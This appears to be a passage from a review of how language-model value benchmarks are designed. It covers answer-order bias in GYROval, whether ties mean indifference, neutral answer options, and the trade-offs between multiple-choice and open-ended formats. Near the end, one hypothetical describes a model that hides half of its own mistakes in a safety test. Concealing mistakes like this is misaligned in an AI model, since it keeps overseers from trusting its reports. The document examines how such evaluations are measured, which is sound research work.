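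Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, instead kept the options in a fixed order because a pilot had found no substantial order effect. Their records don't include the pilot's size, models or results. Their benchmark measures cultural values with 224 scenarios, each offering two reasonable actions, and they gave it to twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one side of a cultural divide, such as secular rather than sacred values.

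This is a serious weakness because the option that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automated check could identify it. On those scenarios, a model that always picked the second option would score 91%, whatever its values. A model with no cultural leaning that picked the second option 60% of the time would score 58% instead of 50%. The second options were also slightly longer on average, which could add to the effect.

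Didenko and colleagues mainly found that the ranking of models stays fairly stable across topics, roles, languages and temperatures. But a model's preference for the second option could also persist across these conditions and help keep the ranking stable, so the stability is weak evidence that the benchmark measures values. The team asked most models each question 30 times and got nearly identical answers. Reversing the options in half of those runs would have been more informative without requiring more runs. The team plans to rerun some models with the options in both orders.

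They also list three checks that work without an answer key: whether each position is chosen half the time when the results from both orders are pooled, the flip rate, and how consistently a model picks the same position.

### Does a tie mean indifference?

If a model picks A in both orders, averaging gives each option 50%. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that this is the right result, because models use "always pick A" to express indifference when they have to choose. In its example, GPT-4o picked A in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. It picked the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Across many models, averaging both orders also made predictions of held-out choices much more accurate.

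*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* supports part of this argument. Seven models chose between two investments, with each pair shown in both orders. They never picked the same position twice in 1,260 comparisons where one investment had a higher return and lower risk. They did so in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% where the two were designed to be about equally attractive.

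These results show that order tends to decide close choices, but they don't show that models use a letter to signal indifference. A fixed letter preference would produce the same pattern, because it can outweigh a small difference between the options but not a large one. It can even outweigh a fairly clear preference. Suppose a model gives the car a content weight of 0.75 and the money 0.25, and has a letter preference of 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. The car then gets a probability of 0.92 as option A and 0.43 as option B, so A is the more probable letter both times. Counting only the top choice in each order gives a tie, although the car's content weight is three times the money's.

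"Always A" therefore shows only that the model's preference between the options is weaker than its preference between the letters. If the letter preference is slight, the model is nearly indifferent between the options, but if it is strong, the model could still clearly favor one of them. The GPT-4o example is similarly limited, because it shows only that the model values the car at somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000. Testing $2,500 and $3,500 would show whether $3,000 was close to a tie.

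Comparing two identical options gives a clearer test, since neither can be better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* scores models on how evenly they treat two labels for the same investment, where 1 is perfectly even. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.00 under three different wordings, so extreme letter probabilities can occur even when the options are identical. Ministral 3 8B scored 0.09 under one wording and 0.72 under another. Such a large change suggests that always choosing one letter is not a settled way for the model to express indifference.

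Another approach is to offer models a neutral answer. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave 24 models the choices "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as well as the two options. When comparing abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness, models chose one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Forced choices can therefore hide a lot of indecision, although some models may pick a neutral answer simply because it is available. Researchers could test the indifference theory directly by checking whether models give neutral answers to the pairs on which they otherwise always pick A.

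Until someone runs that test, it seems best to report such results as "no preference that survives reordering" rather than as indifference. The difference matters in a safety test of whether a model would report its own mistake or hide it. A 50% score could come from a model that hides half of its mistakes or from one that always picked the first option, and in the second case the score is weak evidence of what the model would do in use.

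### Multiple choice or open answers

Multiple-choice answers are cheap and easy to score automatically. Chetvergov and colleagues planned nearly a million requests for their 35 model setups, which would produce far too many answers for people to read. A fixed set of questions also makes it easier to compare models over time.

Open-ended answers are closer to how people use models and don't depend on a list of options, but interpreting them can introduce errors. Chetvergov and colleagues used five automated methods to identify the values in the same free-form answers. Four of the methods agreed with the fifth on the leading value for between 31% and 82% of answers. Changing the scoring method could therefore change a model's apparent values even if its answers stayed the same.

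Across 17 model setups, the value rankings from forced choices and free-form answers agreed only moderately, with a median correlation of 0.50. Ratings of individual responses had a correlation of 0.43 with free-form answers and 0.73 with forced choices. Didenko and colleagues note that a standard values questionnaire in the same study had a median correlation of only 0.04 with free-form answers. Asking about concrete situations seems to matter more than whether the model rates responses or chooses between them. Unreliable scoring of the free-form answers may have lowered all the correlations that involve them.

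The agreement between a model's stated values and its choices can also depend on which answers researchers allow. Mahajan and colleagues compared the values that models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the researchers allowed neutral answers only in the abstract questions. When they also allowed them in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The rankings excluded neutral answers, so the dilemma rankings were based on only a few clear choices.

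There is less evidence about actual behaviour, and it is less encouraging. Didenko and colleagues cite two findings. Shen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 between models' measured values and their ratings of matching actions, and Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 with behaviour in a donation task. Neither finding shows whether open answers predict behaviour better than multiple choice, so the main argument for open answers is that they resemble ordinary use. For dangerous knowledge, hiding the options removes some ways of guessing, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure which format better predicts how much a model would help an attacker.

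Multiple choice therefore makes most sense for screening many models and spotting changes between versions, with open-ended tests used for results that would affect a release. Comparisons between versions still need care, because a new version can have a different letter or position preference. If a new version picked the second option ten percentage points more often in GYROval's fixed order, its score could rise by about eight points with no change in its values.
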